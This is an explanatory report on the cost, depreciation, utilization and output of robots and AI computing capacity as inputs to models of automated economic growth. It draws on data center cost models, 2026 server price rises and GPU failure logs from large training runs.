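# Cost, depreciation and output of robots and AI computing as inputs to growth estimates

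## What a growth calculation needs to know about machine workers

Economists and AI researchers have modeled how fast an economy could grow if robots and computers did the work that people now do. In such an economy, factories would make the machines that staff the next factories. The speed of this cycle depends on figures such as what a machine costs, how much it produces in a year and how long it lasts.

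Published growth forecasts differ widely. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) contrasts a widely cited estimate that AI will add about 1 percent to US output over a decade with his own calculation that a fully automated economy would double its physical output roughly every year. The low estimate essentially assumes that AI keeps its 2023 abilities, so much of the gap comes from disagreement about whether machines can replace workers at all. People who agree that machines can replace workers still disagree about how much the machines cost, how long they last and how much they produce.

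### Why the supply of workers limits growth today

A bakery that buys a second oven needs someone to work it. Similarly, Binder points out that if an economy built many extra factories, nobody would be free to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of what they reinvest only replaces worn-out equipment.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. For labor and capital it is at most about one, according to Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, so the scarcer of the two limits output. In the textbook case, with an elasticity of exactly one and a third of income going to capital, doubling the number of machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26 percent. Doubling output takes eight times the machines. Because wear rises in proportion to the number of machines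 while output rises more slowly, replacement eventually takes all of the economy's saving and the stock of machines stops growing. Growth then has to come from more workers or from technology that makes each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek put the pace of that technology in the developed world at about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution.

When equipment can do everything a worker does, the supply of workers no longer limits growth, and each new machine adds as much output as the last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the result as an industrial base that extracts materials, makes parts and assembles robots, and so doubles many times.

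Researchers disagree about how completely machines must replace workers. Binder argues that if people still had to handle one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before labor ran short. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews models in which a few essential tasks that are hard to automate keep growth modest even when machines do nearly everything else. The calculations below assume full replacement.

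### The worker-equivalent

A growth calculation needs a common unit to compare machines with people. A worker-equivalent is the robots and computing capacity needed to do what one full-time human worker does in a year of about 2,000 working hours. Office work requires only computing capacity, while physical work also requires robots.

Four quantities describe machine workers in a growth calculation. Capital cost is the price of buying and installing the equipment. Output per year is the value of the work it does, minus running costs such as power and repairs. The depreciation rate is the share of the stock lost each year, and utilization is the share of hours or capacity used productively.

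Utilization is easy to overlook and can change an answer severalfold. A year has 8,760 hours, so a robot that never stopped would do the work of 4.4 people who each work about 2,000 hours. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical post revised in May 2026, rounds this to four people. At that rate, a $30,000 robot body costs about $7,500 per worker-equivalent, compared with $30,000 if it works only a single human shift.

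A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s measures a computer's speed in operations per second. Erdil and Besiroglu adopt an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, or one petaFLOP/s. A computer running at that speed for a year performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. At their hardware price, a dollar of equipment performs 2 × 10^18 FLOP a year, so equipment that matches one brain costs about $15,000.

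That calculation counts every hour of the year, including the hours a person sleeps. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the same brain estimate but counts only the 2,000 working hours, which reduces the requirement to 0.23 petaFLOP/s of continuous computing, or about 7 × 10^21 FLOP a year. At Erdil and Besiroglu's hardware price, this change alone would cut the cost per worker to about $3,400.

### The one-capital growth rule

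Suppose the economy has a single kind of capital: machines that can make more machines. Call the value of the stock K. Each dollar of machines yields A dollars of net output a year, so A is a machine's yearly net output divided by its purchase price. Owners spend a share s of that output on new machines, and depreciation removes a share d of the stock. The stock therefore changes by sAK − dK each year, which is how Trammell and Korinek write it. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

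growth rate = savings share × (net output ÷ capital cost) − depreciation rate

Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build per year. The growth rate doesn't depend on K, the stock of machines, so a billion machines grow at the same percentage rate as a thousand. If engineers keep improving the machines, A rises and growth accelerates. Erdil and Besiroglu treat AI workers in much the same way, as a stock that depreciates and that investment adds to at a given dollar cost per worker, but they also include a separate stock of ordinary capital.

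The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the continuous growth rate. A rate of 0.693 a year means one doubling a year, and a rate of 0.07 means about one doubling a decade.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a humanoid robot that costs $30,000, a projected mass-production price rather than a current one, and replaces labor that costs $30 an hour. Working nonstop, it earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Over a full year of 8,760 hours, it produces about $260,000 of work, nearly nine times its price. If owners reinvest everything in more robots and nothing wears out, the number of robots grows at a continuously compounded rate of about 8.8 per year and doubles every 0.079 years, or about four weeks. A thousand robots would become about six million in a year.

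This is far too fast to be a realistic forecast. A firm can spend its saved wages on robots only if the robot factories, metal supply and power connections already exist, and those would also have to double every four weeks. Binder's doubling time for the whole economy is roughly a year, about thirteen times as long, mainly because the slower-growing stock of factories, machinery and power plants has to grow along with the robots. The $30 wage would also fall as millions of robots competed for the same jobs.

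A robot's running costs affect its payback time less than its working hours do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows $25,000 a year for running costs, which lengthens the $30,000 robot's payback time only from 5.9 weeks to 6.6. If the robot works just one shift, or 2,000 hours a year, it brings in $60,000 and takes six months to pay for itself. By the same rule, the number of robots then doubles in a little over four months.

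### Payback time is not doubling time

Payback time is how long a machine takes to earn its purchase price. With full reinvestment and no depreciation, a large fleet doubles in 0.693 of the payback time, because the added machines earn income that buys still more. If the payback time is six weeks, a single robot needs all six weeks to earn the price of a second, but a fleet of a thousand can buy its first extra robot in about an hour and start earning from it at once.

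*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats payback time and doubling time as the same in its example of a $100,000 robot that does five times the work of a $50,000-a-year employee. The robot's work is worth $250,000 a year, minus $25,000 for power, computing, maintenance and other depreciation, so it pays for itself in under six months. The paper gives six months as the time to double the stock of robots, but the one-capital rule gives just under four.

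Consumption and depreciation push the other way, and they can push much harder. The table applies the rule to both robots and to an invented third machine that costs $100,000 and nets $25,000 a year. (The 20 percent depreciation partly counts wear twice for the second robot, whose running costs already include some.)

| Machine | Payback time | Doubling time if owners reinvest all and nothing depreciates | Doubling time if owners reinvest all and 20% depreciates yearly | Doubling time if owners reinvest half and 20% depreciates yearly |
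|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 robot, about $260,000 a year | 6 weeks | 4.1 weeks | 4.2 weeks | 8.6 weeks |
| $100,000 robot, $225,000 a year | 5.3 months | 3.7 months | 4.1 months | 9 months |
| $100,000 machine, $25,000 a year | 4 years | 2.8 years | 14 years | never; the stock shrinks |

Depreciation matters little when a machine earns several times its price each year. The third machine takes four years to earn back its price, which would satisfy many investors, but depreciation determines whether there is any growth at all.

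*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that returns this high would draw large amounts of outside money into robot production. With that money, the industry could for a while expand its fleet faster than its own earnings allow. The world economy as a whole has no outside lender, so its savings share limits its growth.

### Three things called depreciation

Physical wear is the loss of a machine's ability to work because its parts age or it breaks down. Repairing or replacing the machine uses up steel and labor, so physical wear belongs in the growth rule.

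Obsolescence is the loss of value that occurs when newer equipment can do the same work more cheaply, even though the old machine still functions. Personal computers are the clearest case. *Why Do Computers Depreciate?* (Geske, Ramey and Shapiro, 2004) matched new and used prices for more than a thousand Compaq and Gateway models. A computer's price fell by two-thirds within two years, though the machine could still do the same computations. Most of the loss came from the falling cost of new computers, and the next largest part came from old computers falling behind current technology, including new software and networks. Ageing itself explained almost none of the loss. *How Fast Do Personal Computers Depreciate?*, which also draws on used prices, estimates that computers lose on average roughly half their remaining value with each year of use.

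Accounting depreciation follows a set schedule. A company that assigns its $30,000 robot a useful life of five years may charge $6,000 a year against profit, whether the robot still works like new or has broken down.

In a growth model with fixed technology, depreciation should include only physical wear. Machines in such a model never become obsolete, because no better or cheaper ones arrive, and writing down a machine's value in the accounts uses up no resources. The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a handbook for government statisticians, excludes falls in equipment prices from depreciation when the aim is to find how much investment keeps productive capacity intact, and includes them when the aim is to keep the owners' wealth intact. A growth model needs the measure based on productive capacity.

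The handbook also describes an exception, in which a machine becomes uneconomic without any new invention because other prices change. For example, higher energy prices can make an energy-intensive plant too expensive to run. Rapid automation would change many prices at once, so machines could still lose some value this way even if technology stopped advancing.

Modelers often use official depreciation rates. The US figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion* are typically 10 to 20 percent a year for equipment and 2 to 4 percent for structures. Much of this is obsolescence, so the rates overstate the loss in a model where technology is fixed. They may also understate it, because they are set per calendar year, and a robot working around the clock could wear out faster than a machine used for one shift. If wear were proportional to hours of use, a rate of 15 percent a year on a single shift would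 become 66 percent in continuous use. That would lengthen the four-week doubling time by only a few days, but it would make a machine with ordinary returns unprofitable.

A machine can lose value without losing working capacity, even when it isn't becoming obsolete. *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* (Whelan, 2002) gives the example of a lightbulb that burns at full power for exactly ten years. The bulb loses about 10 percent of its value a year as its end approaches, but gives the same light throughout. The difference is large for a growth model. If the stock of bulbs doubles every year, the bulbs that fail today were bought a decade ago, when buyers bought about a thousandth as many. Less than 0.1 percent of the stock then fails each year, but a modeler who inferred depreciation from resale prices would subtract 10 percent.

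### The user cost of capital

The growth rule describes a whole stock of machines. A single firm choosing between a robot and an employee compares the wage with the yearly cost of using the robot, which economists call the user cost of capital. In the form that Geske and colleagues give:

user cost = price × (interest + depreciation − expected price gain)

The price gain is the yearly change in the price of new equipment of the same quality. When that price is falling, the gain is negative, and subtracting it raises the cost. Suppose interest is 5 percent, wear reduces a robot's value by 15 percent a year, and new robots get 10 percent cheaper each year. The $30,000 robot then costs its user 30 percent of its price, or $9,000 a year, which is about $1 an hour if it runs continuously and $4.50 an hour if it runs a single shift. If robot prices held steady, it would cost $6,000 a year.

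So a fall in equipment prices is part of the user cost, because the owner bears it, but it should not be counted as a loss of machines in the growth rule. The OECD handbook allows statisticians to drop the price term when equipment prices move roughly with general inflation, but warns that doing so can cause bias when those prices show a marked trend, as computer prices do.

Interest rates would rise above 5 percent in a robot boom. Trammell and Korinek note that once capital reproduces itself, the interest rate has to match the return on capital, since nobody would lend at 5 percent if owning a robot returned several hundred percent. At the returns in the worked example, the interest term would be much larger than the other two, and renting the robot would cost about as much as its work was worth.

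## Engineering models of what AI computing capacity costs to build

The figure of $15,000 for a computer that matches one brain is based on a single hardware price. Modelers can estimate such a price in more detail by pricing a whole data center part by part. They choose the size of the facility, count the equipment needed to fill it, multiply each count by a unit price and add up the results.

### Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data center

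Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, built a model of this kind for a typical US data center owned by a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies. The facility has one gigawatt of power for its computing equipment, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. All its servers are Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems, cabinet-sized racks that each hold 72 AI chips (GPUs) and 36 ordinary processors. A rack draws up to 132 kilowatts, according to theCUBE Research's *The Fifth Pillar with a Hard Hat*, so a gigawatt can power about 7,600 racks containing about 545,000 GPUs.

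Epoch takes its server and networking prices from public estimates by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. For example, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) gives a price of $3.1 million for a GB200 NVL72 rack alone and $3.9 million with networking, storage and other items. Epoch estimates the building cost from a construction price index for the main US markets and adds 7 to 10 percent for liquid cooling. For the substations that connect the site to the grid, it combines standard unit costs with the transformer capacity the site needs. For the fiber-optic link, it multiplies a typical distance by a cost per kilometer. Land doesn't wear out, so Epoch counts only the yearly return the owner could have earned by investing the money elsewhere.

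Building and equipping the facility costs $38 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and running it costs another $0.9 billion a year, mostly for electricity.

### Turning a purchase price into a yearly cost

Servers last a few years and buildings last much longer, so their prices can't simply be added to a yearly power bill. Epoch converts each price into an equal yearly payment that repays it with interest by the end of the equipment's life, as a fixed-rate mortgage does. The ratio of that payment to the price is the capital recovery factor:

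capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly interest rate and n is the life in years. The formula follows from requiring that the payments, each discounted at rate r for the years until it is due, add up to the purchase price.

Epoch converts purchase prices into annual costs by multiplying them by 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. Its interest rate is the average cost of capital in the computer services industry, and its server lives come partly from cloud companies' accounts. A rate of 9.5 percent gives both factors if servers and networking last 5.5 years and buildings last 15, although other combinations do too. At a factor of 0.24, a $3 million rack costs $720,000 a year. Spreading the price over 5.5 years without interest would give $545,000 a year.

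The whole facility costs about $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. An earlier version of the model, for a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's older H100 chips, gave $10.8 million per megawatt. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts a hyperscaler's cost of owning and running a GB200 chip at $1.86 an hour, which comes to $8.9 billion a year for 545,000 chips. This total is close to Epoch's, but the two are not fully independent, because Epoch's server prices also come from SemiAnalysis.

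Servers make up 60 percent of the yearly total, or $5.1 billion. Dividing that by 0.24 gives a purchase price of about $21 billion. The other published totals roughly determine how the rest is split, but because the two factors are rounded, the division between networking and buildings is uncertain by a couple of billion dollars.

| Capital item | Approximate cost | Share of the $38 billion |
|---|---|---|
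| Servers | $21 billion | 56% |
| Networking | $3–5 billion | 8–13% |
| Building, substations and fiber | $12–14 billion | 32–37% |

Substations and fiber are small items, since Epoch AI lists servers, the facility and networking as the three largest costs. The building figure is also plausible. The property firm JLL forecasts that data center construction will average $11.3 million per megawatt worldwide in 2026, or $11.3 billion for a gigawatt, according to Quartz.

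The yearly total depends heavily on how long the computing equipment lasts. For the same purchase price, Epoch's $8.5 billion rises to about $13 billion with a three-year life and falls to about $7 billion with a seven-year life. These figures assume ordinary interest rates. Equipment life would matter much less to the yearly cost, and interest much more, at a rate of 50 percent, which is possible in an economy that doubles every year or two. The recovery factor, the share of the purchase price charged each year to cover depreciation and interest, is 0.40 for a three-year life and 0.20 for a seven-year life at 9.5 percent interest. At 50 percent, the factors are 0.71 and 0.53.

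The cost of capital in the one-capital growth rule should be the $38 billion, not the yearly total of $8.5 billion. The rule already subtracts depreciation, so using the yearly total would count depreciation twice. The yearly total also includes interest, which should be left out because it is income for someone else in the same economy and uses up no steel or labor.

### The price of a petaFLOP/s

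Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that a data center costs $4.5 million per GB200 rack. They averaged estimates from several sources, adjusting those meant for traditional data centers to allow for liquid cooling and denser equipment. The rack itself accounts for $3 million, or 67 percent. Electrical systems cost $530,000, cooling and ventilation $380,000, the building $240,000, land $120,000 and everything else $240,000.

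At 7,600 racks per gigawatt, their figure comes to $34 billion, about $4 billion less than Epoch's. Networking between racks could explain much of the gap, since they don't list it as a separate item.

Other estimates of the total cost of a gigawatt vary more widely. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites estimates of $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* uses $44 billion. Estimates of the rack price alone also differ. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America* allows just over $5.6 billion for nearly 2,200 racks, or about $2.5 million each.

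*The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from a smaller unit, a server with eight GPUs. The server costs $275,000, and its share of the building, cooling, power equipment and networking brings the total to $425,000. The server runs at about 30 petaFLOP/s, or 3.75 per GPU. At the same speed per GPU, a GB200 rack would deliver 270 petaFLOP/s.

That speed is a peak rate for the FP8 format, which stores each number in 8 bits. Many AI calculations use 16-bit formats such as BF16, which are more exact but have about half the peak speed. Real programs also fall short of the peak, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Patel and Nishball measured the shortfall by training a large language model, Llama 3 405B, on clusters of 576 to 2,304 H100 chips. The chips reached about 43 percent of their FP8 peak and 54 percent of their BF16 peak.

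The table applies those percentages to all three estimates of capital cost.

| Estimate | Capital cost | Per petaFLOP/s, peak FP8 | Per petaFLOP/s, achieved FP8 | Per petaFLOP/s, achieved BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, eight-GPU server | $425,000 | $14,000 | $33,000 | $52,000 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, GB200 rack | $4.5 million | $17,000 | $39,000 | $62,000 |
| Epoch AI, per GB200 rack | $5.0 million | $19,000 | $43,000 | $69,000 |

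The three estimates differ by no more than a third, and at peak speed their range includes the $15,000 derived from Erdil and Besiroglu's hardware price. The true spread may be smaller, because the conversion ignores the GB200's higher speed. If the GB200 ran a third faster than 3.75 petaFLOP/s, the two rack estimates would fall to about $12,500 and $14,000 at peak.

The cost of computing capacity depends much more on which speed is used than on which estimate is used. It is 3.7 times as high at achieved BF16 speed as at peak FP8 speed. *The AI Industrial Explosion* allots each worker 0.23 petaFLOP/s of continuous computing, which would cost $3,300 to $4,300 at peak FP8 speed but $12,000 to $16,000 at achieved BF16 speed. Growth studies that divide a server's price by its rated speed therefore get the lowest cost figure.

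The achieved share also depends on software. When Patel and Nishball trained an older model, GPT-3, on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software, the BF16 share rose from 34 to 54 percent during 2024, so the same equipment did over 50 percent more work.

FLOP/s also leaves out how chips are linked and how they handle memory, which can matter as much as their arithmetic speed. A GB200 costs 1.6 to 1.7 times as much per chip as an H100, including its share of networking and storage. Yet in SemiAnalysis' comparison, producing a million tokens (word fragments) with the DeepSeek R1 model costs 8 to 11 cents on GB200 racks and $0.59 to $2.18 on H100s. The H100 cost is 7 times as high when users accept slow replies and 20 times as high when they want fast ones.

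### What the 2026 shortages did to prices

Rack prices of about $3 million date from 2025 and the very start of 2026, before server makers passed on most of a steep rise in memory prices. Early in 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Advanced chip-making capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, was also tight. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main kind of working memory, was 369 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4 percent higher. The average price per unit had therefore risen about 4.5-fold.

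Server prices rose far less, because memory is only part of a server. Ford and King (2026) report in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* that some of Nvidia's biggest customers learned in August that systems shipped from early 2027 would in many cases cost over 15 percent more. In November, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Supermicro were demanding up to 45 percent more than the prices in signed contracts.

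The 45 percent increase is the top of the range. Faisal (2026), in *Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro Are Hiking AI Server Prices*, cites a Financial Times report in which a person familiar with the market said GPU server prices had risen by 20 to 30 percent or more. Servers with only ordinary processors had at least tripled in price. The trading firm XTX Markets sued Dell over a surcharge of $62 million, about 11 percent, on a $549 million order. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reports that other financial firms paid the higher prices because they considered the computing worth it.

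A 25 percent rise in server prices would lift the cost of Epoch's $38 billion facility to about $43 billion, and a 45 percent rise would lift it to about $47 billion. The cost per petaFLOP/s at peak FP8 would rise from $19,000 to $21,000 or $23,000, respectively. For a growth estimate, either increase is modest compared with the 3.7-fold gap between peak and achieved speeds.

Newer equipment can also cost more per rack but less per unit of work. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects a gigawatt of data center capacity using Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, to cost up to $47 billion, at roughly $9.1 million per rack, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that, in early tests on engineering samples, Vera Rubin delivered five times the performance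 per dollar of a GB200 rack when running DeepSeek R1. A growth model with fixed technology should therefore take price and speed from the same generation of chips.

### Power plants, waiting time and profit margins

Epoch assumes that the grid supplies all the electricity, and Carpinelli and colleagues also leave out dedicated power plants. On-site generation costs roughly $1,000 to $2,900 per kilowatt, according to theCUBE Research's survey of turbines, engines and fuel cells. Epoch's facility draws about 1.14 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads, so an on-site plant would add $1.1–3.3 billion, or 3 to 9 percent, to the capital cost. A company on the grid pays for power plants through its electricity bill instead. An economy that doubled its data centers every year would have to build the power plants to supply them at the same pace.

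GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers* compares the two countries using the 100-megawatt model that Epoch's model is based on. That model also leaves out differences in how long a large site waits for a grid connection. At 9.5 percent interest, a finished $38 billion facility that stood idle for a year would cost its owner $3.6 billion in interest alone.

Chip makers' profits are a larger issue. The models include them, but a growth calculation may need to remove them. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of production, is about 70 percent. Bernstein estimates in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* that Nvidia's gross profit makes up about 29 percent of all spending on AI data centers. That would be $11 billion of Epoch's $38 billion. The foundry that manufactures the GPUs receives only about $1.1 billion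 per gigawatt.

Nvidia's margin is a cost to a company buying racks, but for the economy as a whole most of it is a transfer that uses no steel, labor or factory time, and Nvidia's owners can reinvest it. A calculation of how fast machines can reproduce themselves should therefore use resource cost, the value of what production uses up. Removing the whole $11 billion margin would leave $27 billion, or about $13,000 per petaFLOP/s at peak FP8, and each dollar of computing equipment would produce 1.4 times as much.

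Removing the entire margin may go too far, because part of it pays the engineers who design the chips and write their software, which is a real use of labor. A model with fixed technology can leave out this work because each chip is designed only once, but a model in which chips keep improving has to include it.

Memory prices rose 4.5-fold in a year. The labor and materials that go into each chip can't have risen by a similar amount, so most of the increase is extra profit from scarcity, which a growth model should ignore by the same reasoning. But memory makers shipped only about 4 percent more even at those prices, and a model with one fixed price per petaFLOP/s can't represent that supply limit.

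## Operating records of power, cooling, failures and idle time

Once a data center is built, its owner pays for electricity, cooling, staff and repairs. Some capacity goes unused because machines break down or have no work to do.

### Electricity, cooling and upkeep

Epoch AI assumes that the computing equipment in its one-gigawatt facility draws 71 percent of its power capacity on average. The building draws more than its computers do. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity that a whole facility uses divided by the electricity that its computing equipment uses. Epoch's value of 1.14 means an extra 14 percent, mostly for cooling and for losses in power equipment. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the yearly bill is:

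1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = $591 million

That is about 7 percent of the facility's $8.5 billion yearly cost and two-thirds of its $0.9 billion in running costs. The remaining $0.3 billion covers maintenance, staff, land, water and taxes. If robots did all the maintenance and staff work for free, the yearly cost would fall by less than 4 percent.

Maintenance is the least certain of these items. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) puts the hourly cost of an Nvidia A800 chip at $0.64 for depreciation, $0.08 for power and $0.06 for maintenance. It assumes maintenance costs 3 percent of the purchase price a year. On Epoch's $21 billion of servers, 3 percent would be $630 million a year, twice what Epoch allows for everything except electricity. Epoch's lower figure has somewhat better support because Epoch checked its maintenance estimate against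 company filings. Even the higher figure would add no more than 7 percent to the yearly cost.

Epoch's figure for running costs, $0.9 billion a year, is 2.4 percent of the $38 billion purchase price. In the growth rule, running costs therefore reduce the annual output of each dollar of capital by 2.4 cents. If electricity prices doubled, they would reduce it by another 1.6 cents.

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which fans or circulating liquid must carry away. Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, cools its 1,456 H100 chips with water that enters at 30 °C and leaves at 36 °C. Water this warm needs little refrigeration because it can release its heat outdoors, helped by evaporation. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) estimates a year's electricity consumption from 273 days of readings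 in 2025. By this estimate, the H100s and their storage used 8,512 megawatt-hours, and their share of the cooling and power equipment used 1,787, which gives a PUE of 1.21. At that PUE, Epoch's electricity bill would be $36 million higher.

### How often GPUs fail

The best failure records come from companies training large language models. Thousands of GPUs work in step on one model, so a single fault usually stops them all, and a log records every stop. Engineers then restart the job from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

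*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, records interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Over a combined 2,424 GPU-years, that is 0.17 interruptions per GPU-year. Meta attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, or roughly 0.13 per GPU-year.

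*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, or 0.10 per GPU-year if each server held eight GPUs.

Nvidia's newer B200 chips have a shorter record. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 of them in a Korean training project. Operators recorded 17 failures in 55 days, or 0.22 per GPU-year. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.36, so the B200 may be no less reliable than the H100.

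Records from two older projects differ widely. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports one or two GPU failures a week on the 384 GPUs that trained the BLOOM model, a rate similar to Llama 3's. Training of Meta's OPT model was interrupted much more often, over 40 times in two weeks on 992 GPUs.

| Training job or cluster | GPUs | What was counted | Events per GPU-year |
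|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 992 | Interruptions of all kinds | more than 1 |
| BLOOM | 384 | GPU failures | 0.14–0.27 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | Unexpected interruptions | 0.17 |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | Interruptions | 0.10 |
| Lablup's B200 cluster | 504 | Recorded failures | 0.22 |

These rates are only a rough guide to other clusters or periods. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, which is 0.29 per GPU-year, nearly three times the rate of the 32,000-GPU job. A cluster that large spans several buildings and needs a bigger network, which may explain part of the increase. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) reports that the failure rate in one cluster of 16,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, varied sevenfold over time.

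### Which parts fail, and what fixes them

In the Llama 3 log, 148 of the 419 interruptions came from faulty GPUs and 72 from the high-bandwidth memory packaged with them. (The report lists the share from faulty GPUs as 30.1 percent, but its counts give 35 percent.) Another 54 came from software bugs and 35 from network switches and cables.

In the later Meta job, memory was the leading cause, at 23 percent. Another 18 percent came from devices on the server's internal data connections, including storage drives with a firmware bug. Faults in the GPU's computing circuits had fallen to 7 percent, and Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop to fixes for specific faults and quicker removal of misbehaving GPUs.

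Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, reached a different conclusion about memory. In 855 days of error logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, they found that memory went over 30 times as long between errors as other GPU hardware. But they left out nearly 39,000 memory errors, almost all from a single GPU. They also counted logged errors, whereas Meta counted stopped jobs, and Delta's main GPUs were older models than Meta's H100s.

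Most interruptions don't destroy a chip. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures had an Nvidia driver error code for a GPU fault, and the standard remedy for all ten was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. User code and planned restarts also interrupt training. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, traced 41 of 62 memory-access errors in large training jobs to users' own code. Across all of ByteDance's training jobs over three months, 17 percent of incidents were deliberate restarts by engineers to change code or data.

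Some faults need a technician or a new part. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, and that many cases needed repair by the vendor. If those rates refer to eight-GPU servers, they equal 0.03 to 0.08 failures per GPU-year. The interruption rates of 0.10 to 0.22 per GPU-year in the more recent logs are therefore best treated as a rough upper limit on how often GPUs fail permanently.

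### Capacity lost to failures

Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which a job makes useful progress. It exceeded 90 percent for Llama 3 and reached 95 to 97 percent in the later Meta job. ByteDance reached up to 97 percent over three months on 9,600 GPUs. *ReviveMoE* reports that Meta spent 56 percent of training time on the older OPT project dealing with failures.

Larger training jobs lose more of their time to failures. Salpekar and colleagues found that a job on 100,000 GPUs spends about 10 of every 18 minutes restarting, which leaves 44 percent of the time for training. They raised this to 80 percent by splitting the GPUs into groups, so that a fault stops only one group.

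AI workers doing separate tasks wouldn't all stop when one machine failed, so the capacity lost would depend on how long each repair takes. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* assumes a hardware failure takes three to five days to repair. At Llama 3's hardware failure rate, an eight-GPU server would fail about once a year, so five-day repairs would idle about 1.5 percent of capacity. If each failure instead took a whole 72-GPU rack out of service for five days, roughly an eighth of capacity would be idle.

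Cui and colleagues estimate that a large job on a cluster like Delta would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity. This range is probably too high for a typical cluster, because they treat every logged GPU error as an outage. Lablup kept three of its cluster's 63 servers, or about 5 percent, as spares.

Machines that slow down are harder to spot than machines that stop. Lablup cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which slow workers wasted 10.4 percent of GPU-hours in production clusters, mainly because of uneven division of work and pauses in software rather than bad hardware. Heat can also slow training. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because GPUs lower their clock speed in the midday heat.

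### How failure rates change with age

New equipment often fails early because some units are defective. On Delta, most of the serious memory faults occurred during testing and affected only a handful of GPUs. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 newly introduced accelerators, where the longest run without a failure rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July. Better fault-handling software contributed to that gain, so the gain doesn't measure hardware reliability alone.

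Evidence on older GPUs comes mainly from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22 percent) had a major failure, either an uncorrectable memory error or a lost connection to the server. Failures peaked at around 3.5 years of service.

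This peak may not reflect ordinary ageing. Both kinds of failure were typical signs of failing resistors on the GPU circuit boards. Few of the GPUs installed from 2016 onward failed, although none had run for more than about three and a half years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) also links reliability closely to how well heat escaped, and *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, finds that GPUs in the top section of each cabinet survived less well than those at the bottom.

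*GATE* (2025), a growth model that simulates the economic effects of AI automation, sets the depreciation of computing capacity at 0.3 a year because Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. But that average includes only the GPUs that failed, and most never failed in service, so it underestimates how long the GPUs last.

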